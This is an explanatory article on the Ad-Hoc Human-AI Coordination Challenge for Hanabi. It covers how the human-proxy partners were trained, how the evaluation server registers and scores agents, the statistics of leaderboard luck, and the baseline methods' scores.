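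Information per play = pieces of information known about the cards played ÷ (2 × number of cards played)

Communicativeness = hints given ÷ turns on which a hint token was available

Colour and number each count as one piece of information. If a player plays four cards and knows both facts about two of them, one fact about the third and nothing about the fourth, their information per play is 5/8, or 0.63. If a player hints on 12 of the 20 turns when a token is available, their communicativeness is 0.6.

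Canaan and colleagues divided each measure into 20 bands, which gives 400 combinations, and used an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites to find the agent in each that scored highest when paired with a copy of itself. Every agent was a list of 15 rules from a library of 135. The researchers ran the algorithm three times, testing a million agents and filling about 310 combinations each time. Most of the empty combinations were for agents that rarely hint but play only cards they know a lot about, so a pair of them never learns enough to play anything.

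They then built an agent for the learning track's conditions. It estimated a partner's two numbers over 1,000 games and played the strategy that had done best with the evolved agent in that band. It averaged 10.35 points, while a single fixed strategy, chosen because it did well with the whole pool, averaged 12.04. When the researchers gave the adaptive agent its partner's true numbers, its average rose to 12.72.

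In the run that Canaan and colleagues checked, the agent's estimates were off by an average of 0.11 for communicativeness and 0.27 for information per play, while the bands were only 0.05 wide. They suspect that the agent was changing the behaviour it was measuring. They had calculated the true numbers from games between copies of the same agent. A partner that receives different hints will have more or less information about the cards it plays, even though its rules are the same. A person's play presumably depends on the partner's hints too, so records of games between people may not show how those people would play with an agent.

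### What rule-based partners can test

A pool of hand-written partners takes little compute to run, and anyone can repeat the test once the rules are public. The test can show whether an agent copes with partners that are cautious, reckless or sparing with hints. But in the experiment by Canaan and colleagues, even perfect knowledge of the partner's type added only 0.7 points to the score, so an agent gains little by adapting to partners in such a pool.

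Rule-based partners are an even weaker test of whether an agent can handle conventions. When Canaan and colleagues paired agents from the same band in different runs, the pairs averaged 10.02 points, though the two agents chose the same move in only 62% of situations. Agents paired with copies of themselves averaged 10.04. SAD agents, by contrast, lost most of their points when they changed partners. The evolved agents had almost no private conventions that a new partner could misread, probably because they all drew on one library of mostly literal rules. Regular players on hanab.live do rely on conventions, and Handcrafted, the 2018 pool's one attempt at an agent that used them, could barely play.

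Keeping the partner pool secret only partly solves the problem of agents fitting one pool too closely. Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2019) point out in *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* that secret pools make results hard to reproduce. They propose publishing the program that generates partners and drawing a new pool for each test. This protects against agents memorising particular partners, but a new pool will only include partners who play like people if the generator can produce them.

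Canaan and colleagues chose information per play partly because human beginners usually play only cards they know everything about, while experienced players act on less information. They left open where real players would fall on the two measures. AH2AC2 later used both measures to compare its human proxies with people.

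## How the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge built its human-like partners

Only one partner in the 2018 Hanabi contest relied on conventions, and it played very poorly. For AH2AC2, Dizdarević and colleagues trained partners on records of people's games instead of writing rules by hand. They made four human proxies, two for two-player Hanabi and two for three-player. Each proxy began as a behavioural cloning model and then practised with copies of itself, with a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. This second step is a form of human-regularised reinforcement learning, which other researchers had already used for the board game Diplomacy, driving and Hanabi.

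### The recorded games

The records come from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live. Dizdarević and colleagues state that all the games follow the H-Group conventions. Two-player teams averaged 23.09 points out of 25, and three-player teams averaged 22.94.

The researchers set aside 858 two-player and 221 three-player games for comparing models during development, and the same numbers again for final tests. They published the development games and 1,000 more of each kind, so entrants have 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games to learn from. The rest of the collection is private.

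These teams were unusually successful. The lowest score in the full collection is 1 with two players and 2 with three, so no team in it lost its third life and scored zero. Even the lowest scores may not come from bad play. The shortest two-player game lasted two moves, too few to finish, so the players probably abandoned it.

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, compared the published two-player AH2AC2 games with the 425 hanab.live games analysed in *The Convention Gap*. The AH2AC2 games average about 23.4 points, with none below 13, while the other 425 average 18.52. Fukushima and Puphal describe the AH2AC2 games as selected by score.

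This matters because players probably misunderstand each other most often in the games they lose. An agent that does not know the conventions will cause many misunderstandings, and the records contain few examples of how people respond to them.

### Cloning the players

To train the clones, Dizdarević and colleagues split each game into one record per player, containing only what that player could see. Each clone is a neural network with a memory of earlier moves. At each turn it gives every legal move a probability, and training raises the probability of the move the person made. The researchers also shuffled the colours throughout training so that the clones would treat a red hint the same way as a blue one.

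After each pass through the records, the clone played 5,000 games with copies of itself, always making the move it rated most probable. The researchers kept the version with the highest average score. This choice already favours skill over likeness to people, since the version that scores best in self-play may not be the best at predicting people's moves.

Even the best versions of the clones often scored zero in self-play. The two-player clones did so in 11% and 18% of their games, and the three-player clones in 76% and 66%, an average of 71%. In their other games, they averaged about 22 and 23 points with two players and 21.5 with three, not far below the human players in the records.

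Compounding errors can produce this pattern. People on hanab.live rarely make a wild play, so the records contain few examples of what to do after one. Once a clone makes an odd move, its partner faces a position unlike those in the records and becomes more likely to make an odd move too. A two-player game in the records lasts about 66 moves. If each move had a hypothetical 1% chance of leading to an unfamiliar position, nearly half of all games (1 − 0.99⁶⁶) would reach one.

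The three-player clones learned from fewer than half as many games as the two-player clones. They also chose among 30 possible moves instead of 20, because a player can hint to either of two teammates. In unseen games, they picked the same move as the human player 51% of the time, compared with 67% for the two-player clones.

### Training for score without leaving the clone behind

A partner that scores zero in most of its games is useless for testing other agents. In the second step, each proxy started as an exact copy of its clone and then learned from its own games. Training reduced this quantity, called the loss:

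Loss = (1 − λ) × reinforcement-learning loss + λ × divergence from the clone

The reinforcement-learning loss falls as the proxy learns to earn more points. Dizdarević and colleagues used Independent Proximal Policy Optimisation (IPPO), in which each player learns from its own view of the game and treats its teammates as part of the environment. After a batch of self-play games, IPPO raises the probability of moves that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. It also limits how far one update can shift these probabilities.

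The divergence, known as the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, measures how far the proxy's probabilities are from the clone's in the same situation:

Divergence = sum over all moves of [clone's probability × ln(clone's probability ÷ proxy's probability)]

It is zero when the two agree exactly. Suppose there are three possible moves, and compare two policies that the proxy might adopt:

| | Clone | Policy A | Policy B |
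|---|---|---|---|
| Play the second card | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Hint "red" | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Discard the oldest card | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| **Divergence from the clone** | 0 | 0.03 | 1.17 |

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the divergence counts, from 0, where only points matter, to 1, where only agreement with the clone matters. With λ at 0.2, the penalty adds about 0.005 to policy A's loss and 0.23 to policy B's. Policy B would need a reinforcement-learning loss at least 0.29 lower than policy A's to have the lower total loss.

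This form of divergence penalizes dropping a move much more than adding one. If the clone makes a move 30% of the time and the proxy's probability for it approaches zero, the divergence grows without limit. If the proxy instead gives 30% probability to a move the clone never makes and scales down the others evenly, the divergence is only 0.36. The proxies could therefore acquire some habits that no person had, as long as they kept the common human ones.

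Training also applies the penalty in positions that came up in the proxy's own games but never in the records. The clone's predictions are least reliable there, so the proxy partly imitates unreliable predictions and partly plays for points. Unfamiliar partners will often create such positions.

### What happens without the penalty

To see what the penalty does, Dizdarević and colleagues trained eight two-player agents from a single new clone, changing only λ. The clone averaged 19.53 points with a copy of itself and matched people's moves 67.4% of the time in unseen games. Each agent then played 5,000 self-play games:

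| λ | Perfect games | Zero-score games | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 143 | 0 | 32.7% |
| 0.01 | 247 | 0 | 43.3% |
| 0.08 | 1,351 | 0 | 57.1% |
| 0.13 | 1,599 | 0 | 60.5% |
| 0.20 | 1,821 | 0 | 63.4% |
| 0.30 | 1,564 | 3 | 65.6% |
| 0.50 | 1,280 | 21 | 66.3% |
| 0.70 | 1,166 | 113 | 66.8% |

The agents with λ at 0 and 0.01 scored much higher than the clone in self-play and never scored zero, but their habits were incompatible with the clone's. The clone did worse with them than with a copy of itself, though it did better with most of the other agents. Starting from a model of human play was therefore not enough, because further training for points replaced what the model had learned.

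A very high λ has the opposite drawback. The agent with λ at 0.70 matched people's moves almost as often as the clone did, but it kept some of the clone's tendency to collapse. The average score was highest, at 23.42, when λ was 0.13, and perfect games were most common when it was 0.20. At low values of λ, the divergence kept growing as training continued, so a proxy that trains for longer may need a larger penalty.

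The researchers also trained agents without the penalty, using otherwise the same settings as for the proxies. These agents soon lost the ability to play, even with copies of themselves. In three-player games, one such agent averaged 3.99 points with two copies of itself and 6.93 with two proxies. The clone it started from averaged 7.19 with two copies of itself and 18.92 with two proxies. The eight-agent experiment is better evidence that the penalty preserves conventions. There, the agent without a penalty played well, so weak play can't explain its trouble with the clone.

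That experiment covered only two-player games. Of the four proxies, the two for three-player games have the lowest λ, 0.10 and 0.15, although their clones were the least accurate. Each of these proxies matched people's moves 7 or 8 percentage points less often than its clone did, about the same drop as for the agent with λ = 0.13 in the table. The three-player proxies therefore imitate people less closely than the two-player ones do.

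### Comparing the proxies with the records

Dizdarević and colleagues then checked how the finished proxies played and how closely they resembled the people in the records. The table gives most of their results, with figures for people in brackets. The clones' average scores are calculated from the reported improvements.

| | Proxy 1 | Proxy 2 | Proxy 3 | Proxy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
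| λ | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Average self-play score: clone | 19.6 | 19.0 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| Average self-play score: proxy | 22.55 | 22.97 | 20.88 | 21.21 |
| Zero-score games: clone | 11.42% | 17.70% | 75.82% | 66.02% |
| Zero-score games: proxy | 0.10% | 0.04% | 0.34% | 0.20% |
| Perfect games: clone | 16.12% | 19.88% | 1.34% | 1.80% |
| Perfect games: proxy | 23.86% | 29.66% | 2.76% | 3.88% |
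| Person's move was the proxy's first choice | 63% | 63% | 43% | 44% |
| Person's move was in the proxy's top 10% | 82% | 82% | 71% | 73% |
| Person's move was in the proxy's top 20% | 95% | 95% | 87% | 88% |
| Information per play | 0.43 (0.44) | 0.44 (0.44) | 0.44 (0.42) | 0.44 (0.42) |
| Communicativeness | 0.45 (0.47) | 0.48 (0.47) | 0.47 (0.49) | 0.46 (0.49) |

In self-play, the second training step almost eliminated zero-score games. The two-player proxies score about as well as the people in the records, and the three-player proxies score about two points lower. These results make the proxies dependable partners but provide little evidence about whether they play like people.

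**Cross-play with the clones.** Proxies for the same number of players scored consistently with one another and generally worked well with the clones. For example, the score rose from 7.19 to 18.92 points when a three-player clone joined two proxies. Teams of two clones and one proxy still scored zero in many games, but their median score was 17 or higher in every combination.

The proxies started as copies of these clones and were penalized for departing from them, so some compatibility was expected. The agents trained without a penalty show that compatibility was not guaranteed. The check supports the claim that the proxies kept the conventions the clones had learned, but it cannot detect conventions the clones failed to learn.

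Clones may miss part of what people do. Fukushima and Puphal examined other clones of human Hanabi play and found that they kept the conventions people share with agents trained without human data, but lost some that only people used. The main one was the finesse, which means playing an unhinted card because of a hint about another card. Fukushima and Puphal did not analyze the four proxies, but the proxies learned from the same kind of records by a similar method, and their second round of training would not obviously restore a convention missing from the clone.

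The proxies' first choice matched the person's move in 63% of two-player situations and 43–44% of three-player ones. Choosing at random would match about 5% of the time among the 20 two-player moves and 3% among the 30 three-player moves. Several moves may be reasonable in the same position, so a perfect match is not a realistic target. The researchers therefore also counted how often the person's move was among the proxy's top two or four choices with two players, or its top three or six with three.

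The test games came from the same collection as the training games, so they show how well the proxies predict the moves of this community, not of people in general. Before each prediction, the proxy is given the moves people actually made, so a wrong prediction doesn't affect the rest of the game. The clones did better than the proxies on this test but played very badly in real games, so accuracy on it is a poor guide to how a model will play.

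The last two rows of the table use Canaan and colleagues' measures of how much players know about the cards they play and how often they hint when they can. Dizdarević and colleagues calculated the proxies' values from 50,000 records of their self-play. These all differ from people's values by 0.03 or less.

However, many different ways of playing would produce the same averages. For example, two players might agree that a hint about several cards refers to the right-most one, while the H-Group would read it as the left-most. They could hint as often as H-Group players and know as much about the cards they play, yet still misread most of an H-Group player's hints.

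The most direct evidence about conventions comes from a single two-player game between proxies. The researchers judged each of its 66 moves against the H-Group conventions and found that 58 (88%) followed them. Most of these were routine, such as hinting at a playable card, playing a card after such a hint, or discarding the oldest unhinted card.

Three of the eight errors involved the same blue 3. One player should have played it after a hint but held on to it, using three turns to give two hints and discard a card. Near the end, a misleading green hint led a player to play a green 1 when one was already on the stack. The researchers counted the hint as an error but the play as correct, because it followed the convention. They describe the proxies' mistakes as very human-like, since most came from applying one convention when the situation required another.

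They did not report the same exercise for a game between people, so it is hard to tell whether 88% is high or low. One game is also too few to show whether the proxies use rarer conventions. In the published two-player games, Fukushima and Puphal found that about 1.9% of plays, or roughly one every two games, came right after a hint about a different card. Finesses are only some of these plays, so their absence from the audited game would be unsurprising even if the proxies used them as often as people do.

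### Which people the proxies stand in for

These checks all compare the proxies with records of human play or with models built from such records, and none had people play with the proxies. The proxies could therefore have done well on every check even if people found them confusing as partners, or if they reacted to an unfamiliar agent in a way no person would.

The records also cover a particular kind of player, one who has been taught how to play. H-Group's *The Beginner's Guide* asks newcomers to spend 60 minutes learning the basics before they join a game. Someone who has only read the rulebook may take hints literally or guess at what they imply. In *the depth of hanabi*, Chen (2023) recalls that before he learned the H-Group conventions, the game was still mostly guesswork and perfect scores were rare. Fukushima and Puphal conclude that estimates from hanab.live describe "taught play,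 not typical human play".

Experienced players elsewhere may use other conventions. In the forum thread *can there be a way for beginners to learn how to play*, a user of the gaming site Board Game Arena warns that most players there use a different set, though with a lot of overlap. For example, they do not automatically assume that a colour hint is about a player's oldest unhinted card when it includes that card. An agent that has adapted to the proxies could therefore misread a skilled human partner from another site.

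Dizdarević and colleagues reply that the H-Group conventions are a collection of techniques rather than one strategy. Players learn different parts of the collection and mix them within a game, so the records contain a variety of styles. Chen's account supports this. The H-Group sorts its conventions into levels, numbered from 1 to 25 when he wrote, and its players differ quite a bit in experience.

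However, that variety is mostly in how much of a shared system each person knows, and it doesn't include people who know none of it or who use a rival system. It is also unclear how much of this variety the proxies reproduce. There are only two proxies for each number of players, and each was trained on all players' games together, without data on who made which move. The proxies' consistent scores with one another suggest that they play in compatible ways. This is useful for a stable test, but a group of human strangers might be less uniform.

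The proxies' network weights are fixed before the tests begin, but the researchers argue that their behaviour can still change during a game. A proxy chooses each move based on everything it has seen so far in the game, so an unexpected hint can change what it does for the rest of that game. This is their response to another possible objection, that a person would adjust to an unusual partner and a proxy would not.

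This is true of the network's design, but a proxy may not react as a person would. In training, the proxies saw only people who followed the conventions and copies of themselves, so they had little chance to learn how people deal with a partner who breaks the rules. Each training record also covered only one game, so a proxy could not have learned from the records to change its approach after losing a game to a misunderstanding, as a person can.

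Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the main gap is direct play with people, which they call the "ultimate validation" of the proxies. They propose comparing how people perform with a proxy and with another person, and how people experience each.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) shows what such an experiment could look like. In that study, 94 people each played six rounds of Hanabi: two with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not always favour the same partner. Replacing one of the agents with an AH2AC2 proxy would test whether people play as well with the proxy as with each other. Testing whether the proxies rank agents correctly would also require people to play with the agents that the proxies had scored.

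## How AH2AC2 registers, tests and ranks agents

The proxies' ranking of agents has to be reliable before anyone can compare it with people's ranking. AH2AC2 has several rules meant to keep the proxies' ranking from depending mostly on luck or on how many attempts each team makes. Teams register before they test, their agents play a fixed number of games with proxies that nobody can download, and the results go on a public leaderboard automatically.

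### From the form to the leaderboard

According to AH2AC2's *Evaluation*, a team first describes its planned experiment on a form on the challenge's website. The organisers check that the form is complete and that the plan follows the guidelines, then send the team two private keys, which work like passwords. One key opens a test server, where the agent can play unlimited games, but only with partners that move at random, so the team can find bugs without learning anything about the proxies. The other key opens the official evaluation.

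The agent stays on the team's own computers. In the 2018 Hanabi contest, by contrast, entrants handed over their code. When an official game begins, the AH2AC2 server tells the team's program how many players there are and which seats it controls. According to AH2AC2's *Evaluation API Guide*, the game then repeats three steps:

1. The server sends the program what the player in its seat can see, along with the legal moves.
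2. The program replies with a number that stands for its chosen move.
3. The server carries out the turn and sends the new view, the current score and whether the game has ended.

The program never receives its own cards, the order of the deck or the identity of the proxy it is playing with. In the code in AH2AC2's *Evaluation Environment*, the details for each game are an ID number, the number of players, the seats the team controls and whether it is a test game.

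If games last as long as those between people, the team's agent has to choose more than 50,000 moves in a full run, which is a lot for a slow agent. Dizdarević and colleagues tested the language model DeepSeek-R1 on only 100 games because they lacked the time and resources for more. Teams can shorten a run by playing several games at once, though AH2AC2's *Evaluation Usage Example* recommends fewer than six connections because more could cause games to disconnect. The guides do not explain how the server scores a game that disconnects.

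### How many games, and in which seats

The main text of the paper by Dizdarević and colleagues limits a run to 1,000 games, while the appendix describes 1,000 two-player and 1,000 three-player games. The limit in the main text is therefore probably for each number of players. The example program fits this reading, since it loads one agent for each number of players and the server selects which kind of game comes next.

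The sources also differ on the official key. The paper allows a single run, but the guides give the key "a limited number of uses". Both rules can hold if each game counts as a use, since the server assigns games from a quota attached to the key.

The organisers spread the games evenly over the possible seatings. With two players, the agent can take either seat and play with either proxy, so there are four seatings of 250 games each.

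In three-player games, the team sometimes controls two of the three seats. There are 12 ways to seat one copy of the agent with two proxies (three seats for the agent, and two possible proxies in each of the others), and six ways to seat two copies with one proxy. The published description is consistent with two ways of weighting these arrangements. If all 18 are equally common, the team controls two seats in a third of the games. If the server instead gives equal weight to each choice of seats, regardless of the proxies, the team controls two seats in half of them.

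The difference could affect the ranking. Suppose an agent averages 8 points when it plays with two proxies and 16 when one of its partners is a copy of itself. Its overall average would be 10.7 under the first scheme and 12 under the second. Under either scheme, an agent with private conventions gets some credit for coordinating with itself, which doesn't happen in two-player scoring.

These games also leave a way around the rule that agents see only their own view. When a team controls two seats, the server sends both players' views to the same program. A program that combined them would know every player's cards, including its own. The example program avoids this by running a separate agent with its own memory for each seat, but the interface doesn't require teams to do so.

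### The optional prediction test

After its games, a team can also have its agent predict people's moves in the games that the organisers kept for final tests. The agent sees what the person saw and gives each possible move a probability. The score is the cross-entropy loss, where lower is better:

Loss for one move = −ln(probability given to the move the person made)

If the agent gives the person's move a probability of 0.70, the loss is 0.36. At 0.10 the loss is 2.30, and at 0.001 it is 6.91. An agent that is often confidently wrong can do much worse than one that gives every move the same probability, which would lose about 3.0 on each choice among 20 moves.

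The published losses seem to be averages over more than the players' own choices. For one three-player proxy, the person's move was its first choice 43% of the time, among its top three 71% of the time and among its top six 87% of the time. A move ranked second or third can have a probability of at most 1/2. The limit is 1/4 for a move ranked fourth to sixth and 1/7 for anything lower. Even if every probability were at its limit, the average loss would be:

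0.28 × ln 2 + 0.16 × ln 4 + 0.13 × ln 7 ≈ 0.67

The reported loss is 0.63, which is lower than this minimum. The average probably includes teammates' turns, when the player has nothing to choose and the loss is zero. The files described in AH2AC2's *Data Details* contain an entry for every player on every turn. If the average does include those turns, three-player losses look smaller than two-player ones because players spend more of the game waiting, and the two should not be compared.

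### What hiding the proxies prevents

If the proxies were public, a team could train a best response to them and score well by exploiting habits that no person has. The proxies trained for five billion time steps. An official run gives a team only about 124,000 turns, assuming games of normal length, far too few for training on that scale.

However, a team can record every move the proxies make in those turns. By the end it will have 1,000 games for each number of players, as many as the organisers released in the training files of human games. The team could use these records to build rough copies of the proxies and train a new agent with them.

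The example program starts a fresh agent for each game, as the 2018 contest did, but a team could let its agent keep learning from game to game or replace it partway through the run. The server receives only moves, so it cannot detect either change.

### Registration compared with pre-registration

Dizdarević and colleagues describe the registration form as pre-registration, which they call the gold standard for empirical research. In medicine or psychology, pre-registration usually means filing a dated plan that sets the hypothesis, sample size and analysis before collecting any data. Readers can later check the published paper against that plan.

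AH2AC2 achieves part of this while requiring little of the team. The organisers have already fixed the number of games and the measures, so a team cannot keep playing until its average looks good or pick the measure that makes its agent look best. The form seems to be partly administrative, since according to the guide it helps the organisers understand a team's approach and plan accordingly. The guides do not mention making the forms public, and without them readers cannot compare a team's plan with what it did.

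Automatic publication is supposed to stop teams from hiding bad results, but a team can avoid it by quitting early. Results appear only once all the games are complete, and the team's program receives scores as the games are played, so a team with a poor average after 900 games could stop there. The organisers would have a record of the unfinished run, but leaderboard readers wouldn't know about it unless the organisers chose to list it.

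The paper and the guides also give no limit on how many times a team can register, so preventing repeat attempts probably depends on the organisers' review. A second attempt would give the team another chance to get lucky and let it use what it recorded in the first.

Other benchmarks have stricter published rules. Under the rules of ScanNet, a benchmark for interpreting 3D scans of rooms, researchers must use the training data to choose between versions of a system and run only the final one on the test data. According to TUM's *Register*, the server enforces this by blocking updates to a method's test results for two weeks after each submission. That still allows repeated attempts but makes trying dozens of settings very slow.

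### Whether the data limit can work

The organisers released about 2% of their 147,621 games. Their stated aims were to encourage methods that need little human data and to protect the integrity of the challenge. A team with the full collection could follow the published training method and build proxies much like the hidden ones.

The organisers can keep their own files private, but the games come from a public website, hanab.live. Fukushima and Puphal describe the games they analysed from the site as public logs. For *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima and colleagues started with 1,500 two-player games from the site, close to the 1,858 that AH2AC2 released. A determined team could presumably gather more, possibly including some of the games in the hidden prediction test, which come from the same site.

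In practice, the data limit relies on teams being honest, because the organisers have little chance of catching a team that breaks it. They never receive the agent, and even if they did, they could not tell from its weights exactly which games it had learned from. The limit is even harder to apply to language models, because the company that trained the model may have included Hanabi games or discussions of conventions in the training data without the team knowing.

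Games from the site also need screening. Fukushima and colleagues removed unusable and unfinished games, which left 1,055. Only 425 of these included a play by an account not flagged as a probable bot. It is unclear whether the AH2AC2 games went through a similar check. If many of them involved bots, the proxies partly imitate programs instead of people.

### How much of a ranking is luck

The leaderboard lists each agent's mean and median score, separately for two and three players. The two measures can differ widely for an agent that either coordinates well or fails completely. For example, an agent that scores 23 in 60% of its games and zero in the rest has a mean of 13.8 and a median of 23.

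The standard error estimates how far the average from one run is likely to be from the agent's true average:

Standard deviation of one game = 23 × √(0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 11.27

Standard error over 1,000 games = 11.27 ÷ √1,000 ≈ 0.36

The standard error would be 1.13 over 100 games, the number played in the DeepSeek-R1 test. When two such agents play 1,000 games each, the standard error of the difference between their mean scores is about 0.50, so a gap of less than a point could easily be due to chance.

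Luck matters more as the number of entries grows. Suppose 20 agents are all equally good. The highest of 20 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The agent at the top of the board would therefore appear about 0.67 points better than it really is. A steadier agent benefits much less:

| | 23 points in 60% of games, otherwise zero | Steady agent |
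|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of one game | 11.27 | 2.1 |
| Standard error, 1,000 games | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Standard error, 100 games | 1.13 | 0.21 |
| Expected advantage of the best of 20, 1,000 games | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Expected advantage of the best of 20, 100 games | 2.10 | 0.39 |

The steady agent's scores have about the same standard deviation as those of a two-player proxy playing with a copy of itself. A small difference in score may therefore be real between agents near the top of the scale but due to chance between agents that often score zero.

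Allowing one run per registration does not solve this problem. If 20 teams each enter one equally good agent, luck raises the winning score as much as if one team had entered all 20. A simple remedy would be to have the leading agents play another 1,000 games and rank them on the new scores alone. An agent that came first by luck would then, on average, fall back to its true score.

The median can be even less stable than the mean. An agent that scores 23 in 51% of games and zero in the rest has a true mean of 11.7 and a true median of 23. In about one in four runs of 1,000 games, it would score zero in more than half the games, and the leaderboard would list its median as 0. The percentage of games that end in zero would be more informative, but the initial leaderboard includes neither that percentage nor standard errors.

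These calculations cover only chance variation between games. More games would give a more precise average with the same two proxies, but would not show how much the score would change with other partners.

### Who has entered

The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, with an initial leaderboard that listed only the organisers' own baseline agents. An undated launch post by AH2AC2 has the same results and an invitation for others to register. The post still has "TODO" in place of the link to the paper.

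Chirra and colleagues tested agents with the proxies as recently as November 2026. They played 1,024 games for each seating of an agent with a proxy, so this was not a standard entry. Jakob Foerster, one of the challenge's creators, co-wrote that work, so it is not evidence that outside teams are taking part.

AH2AC2 directs readers to the challenge website for the current leaderboard. The documentation and research using the proxies do not make clear whether any outside team has completed an official run, when the leaderboard last changed, or whether the organisers still accept entries.

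## What agents have scored on AH2AC2, and why

The organisers of AH2AC2 filled the initial leaderboard with eight methods they had tested themselves. Dizdarević and colleagues reported these scores in 2025. "Loss" is the result of the optional prediction test, where lower is better:

| Method | Two players: mean | Median | Loss | Three players: mean | Median | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
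| Off-Belief Learning | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 | – | – | – |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 | 11.89 | 12 | 29.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 | 11.55 | 6 | 5.97 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 | 12.87 | 18 | 6.40 |
| Human-regularised learning | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 | 14.03 | 16 | 0.80 |
| Plain self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 | 6.34 | 0 | 8.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with conventions | 9.91 | 0 | – | 14.62 | 18 | – |
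| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | – | 14.38 | 18 | – |
| Behavioural cloning | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 | 3.31 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Human proxies | 22.76 | 23 | 0.54 | 20.86 | 21 | 0.62 |
| Best response to a full-data clone | 22.59 | 23 | 5.00 | 18.80 | 19 | 7.53 |

The agents in the last two rows learned from the private collection of games, so their scores are reference points. Behavioural cloning, the best response to a clone and human-regularised learning used the 1,000 released training games for each number of players. Off-Belief Learning, Other-Play, Fictitious Co-Play and plain self-play used no human games.

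### Why Off-Belief Learning led two-player games

Hengyuan Hu and others introduced Off-Belief Learning in 2021. It trains agents in levels, each with a fixed assumption about why the partner made its earlier moves.

A level-1 agent assumes that its partner chose every past move at random. A random hint carries only its literal content, so the agent cannot develop private codes. In the earlier example, where a hint has shown that a card is red and two of the nine possible red cards can be played, a level-1 agent puts the chance that the card is playable at 2 in 9. The agent still learns to give useful hints, because a partner who knows more about a card can play it sooner.

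A level-2 agent assumes that its partner plays like a level-1 agent. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that a level-1 agent is three times as likely to say "red" when the card is playable as when it is not. Hearing "red" then raises the odds that the card is playable from 2:7 to 6:7, a 46% chance. A level-3 agent reasons about a level-2 partner in the same way, and the agent on the leaderboard is a level-4 agent. Because the reasoning starts from random play rather than an arbitrary agreement, separate training runs arrive at similar meanings for hints.

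People probably use some of these meanings too. In the one game between proxies that Dizdarević and colleagues audited, 37 of the 66 moves were hints to play a card or correct responses to one. An agent that hints at playable cards and plays the cards its partner hints at can take part in many such exchanges without knowing any H-Group rules. Off-Belief Learning's loss of 1.33 in the prediction test also suggests some overlap, since it is much lower than that of the other methods that used no human games.

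The method's results evidently depend a lot on the network and the training details, so other implementations may not match the 21.04. Dizdarević and colleagues used existing networks, which is why there is no three-player score. When Chirra and colleagues tested a different implementation, trained to level 6, it averaged 24.35 with copies of itself but 14.92 with the AH2AC2 proxies. A level-4 agent from the original implementation averaged 19.70 in the same tests.

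### The other methods without human data

Plain self-play averaged 10.16 with the proxies in two-player games and 6.34 in three-player games, as expected of an agent with private conventions.

Other-Play, the method based on the reasoning in the lever game, removes some of these conventions. In Hanabi it shuffles the colours separately for each player during training, so a rule such as "red means discard your first card" stops working. It removes only conventions that depend on features the designer has specified as interchangeable, so a rule such as "any colour hint means discard your first card" still works. Other-Play's median of 19 and mean of 13.91 suggest that it coordinated well in many games and lost all its lives in many others.

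Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with a large group of partners. Dizdarević and colleagues trained 36 self-play agents, saved each at four points in its training, and trained a final agent as a best response to all 144 versions. The early versions play badly, which exposes the final agent to partners of varying skill. It averaged 14.01 in two-player games. Its partners had many different habits, but they developed all of them in self-play, and nothing in self-play favors the H-Group's habits. The researchers trained the final agent only once because training takes so much computation, so another run might score differently.

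### Why the best predictor scored 2.12

Of the methods limited to the released games, behavioural cloning predicted people's moves best but played worst with the proxies. The two-player clone matched 46% of the moves in unseen games, compared with 67% for clones trained on the full collection. With the proxies, the two-player clone averaged 2.12 points and scored zero in more than half of its games.

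The prediction test can penalize choosing the wrong card to discard as heavily as a disastrous play, but in a game, three failed plays reduce the score to zero.

Suppose the clone has 33 turns in a game, each with the same independent chance of a failed play, and its partner never loses a life. If the chance is 5% per turn, the team loses all three lives in 23% of games. At 15%, it does so in 89%. If the other games averaged 20 points, the overall mean would be about 2.2, close to the clone's actual score.

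More generally, the prediction test was a poor guide to scores with the proxies. Seven of the two-player baselines have both a prediction loss and a mean score with the proxies. Ranking them by each measure puts only 9 of the 21 pairs in the same order (Kendall's tau = −0.14).

### What a thousand human games can add

A weak clone can still be a useful training partner. To train a best response, Dizdarević and colleagues began with ordinary self-play and gradually replaced the agent's partner with the clone. For the last 4 billion of 10 billion steps, the agent played only with the clone. The two-player agent averaged 19.41 with the proxies, although the clone had scored only 2.12. The clone imitated people's habits well enough for the agent to learn something about them, and the agent could learn to avoid situations in which the clone failed.

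The best response did less well with three players, averaging 11.89. Its clone matched only 40% of people's moves, and a team could include two of these unreliable partners.

Human-regularised learning follows the same two steps that produced the proxies, with a penalty weight λ of 0.25. Starting from 1,000 games, rather than the tens of thousands used for the proxies, it averaged 12.76 with two players and 14.03 with three. The penalty keeps the agent close to the clone, even where the clone has learned the wrong thing. A best response has no such penalty, so it can play differently from its partner.

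Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot make good use of a small set of human games. The reference rows partly support this. When the clone was trained on the full collection, the best response's score rose from 19.41 to 22.59 in two-player games and from 11.89 to 18.80 in three-player games. But the best-response agents also differed from the Off-Belief Learning agent in memory. The Off-Belief Learning agent used a network with a memory, while the best-response agents had no memory of earlier turns beyond what the current view of the game contained.

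An agent can score very well with the proxies without playing much like a person. The agent that scored 22.59 did almost as well with the proxies as they do with one another, but its prediction loss was 5.00 and theirs was 0.54, because it gave very low probabilities to many of the moves people made.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, a language model released in January 2025, played without any training on Hanabi. On each turn it received the rules and a written description of the game, including its teammates' latest moves, and had to compare the most promising options before choosing one. A second version of the prompt also explained the H-Group's beginner conventions.

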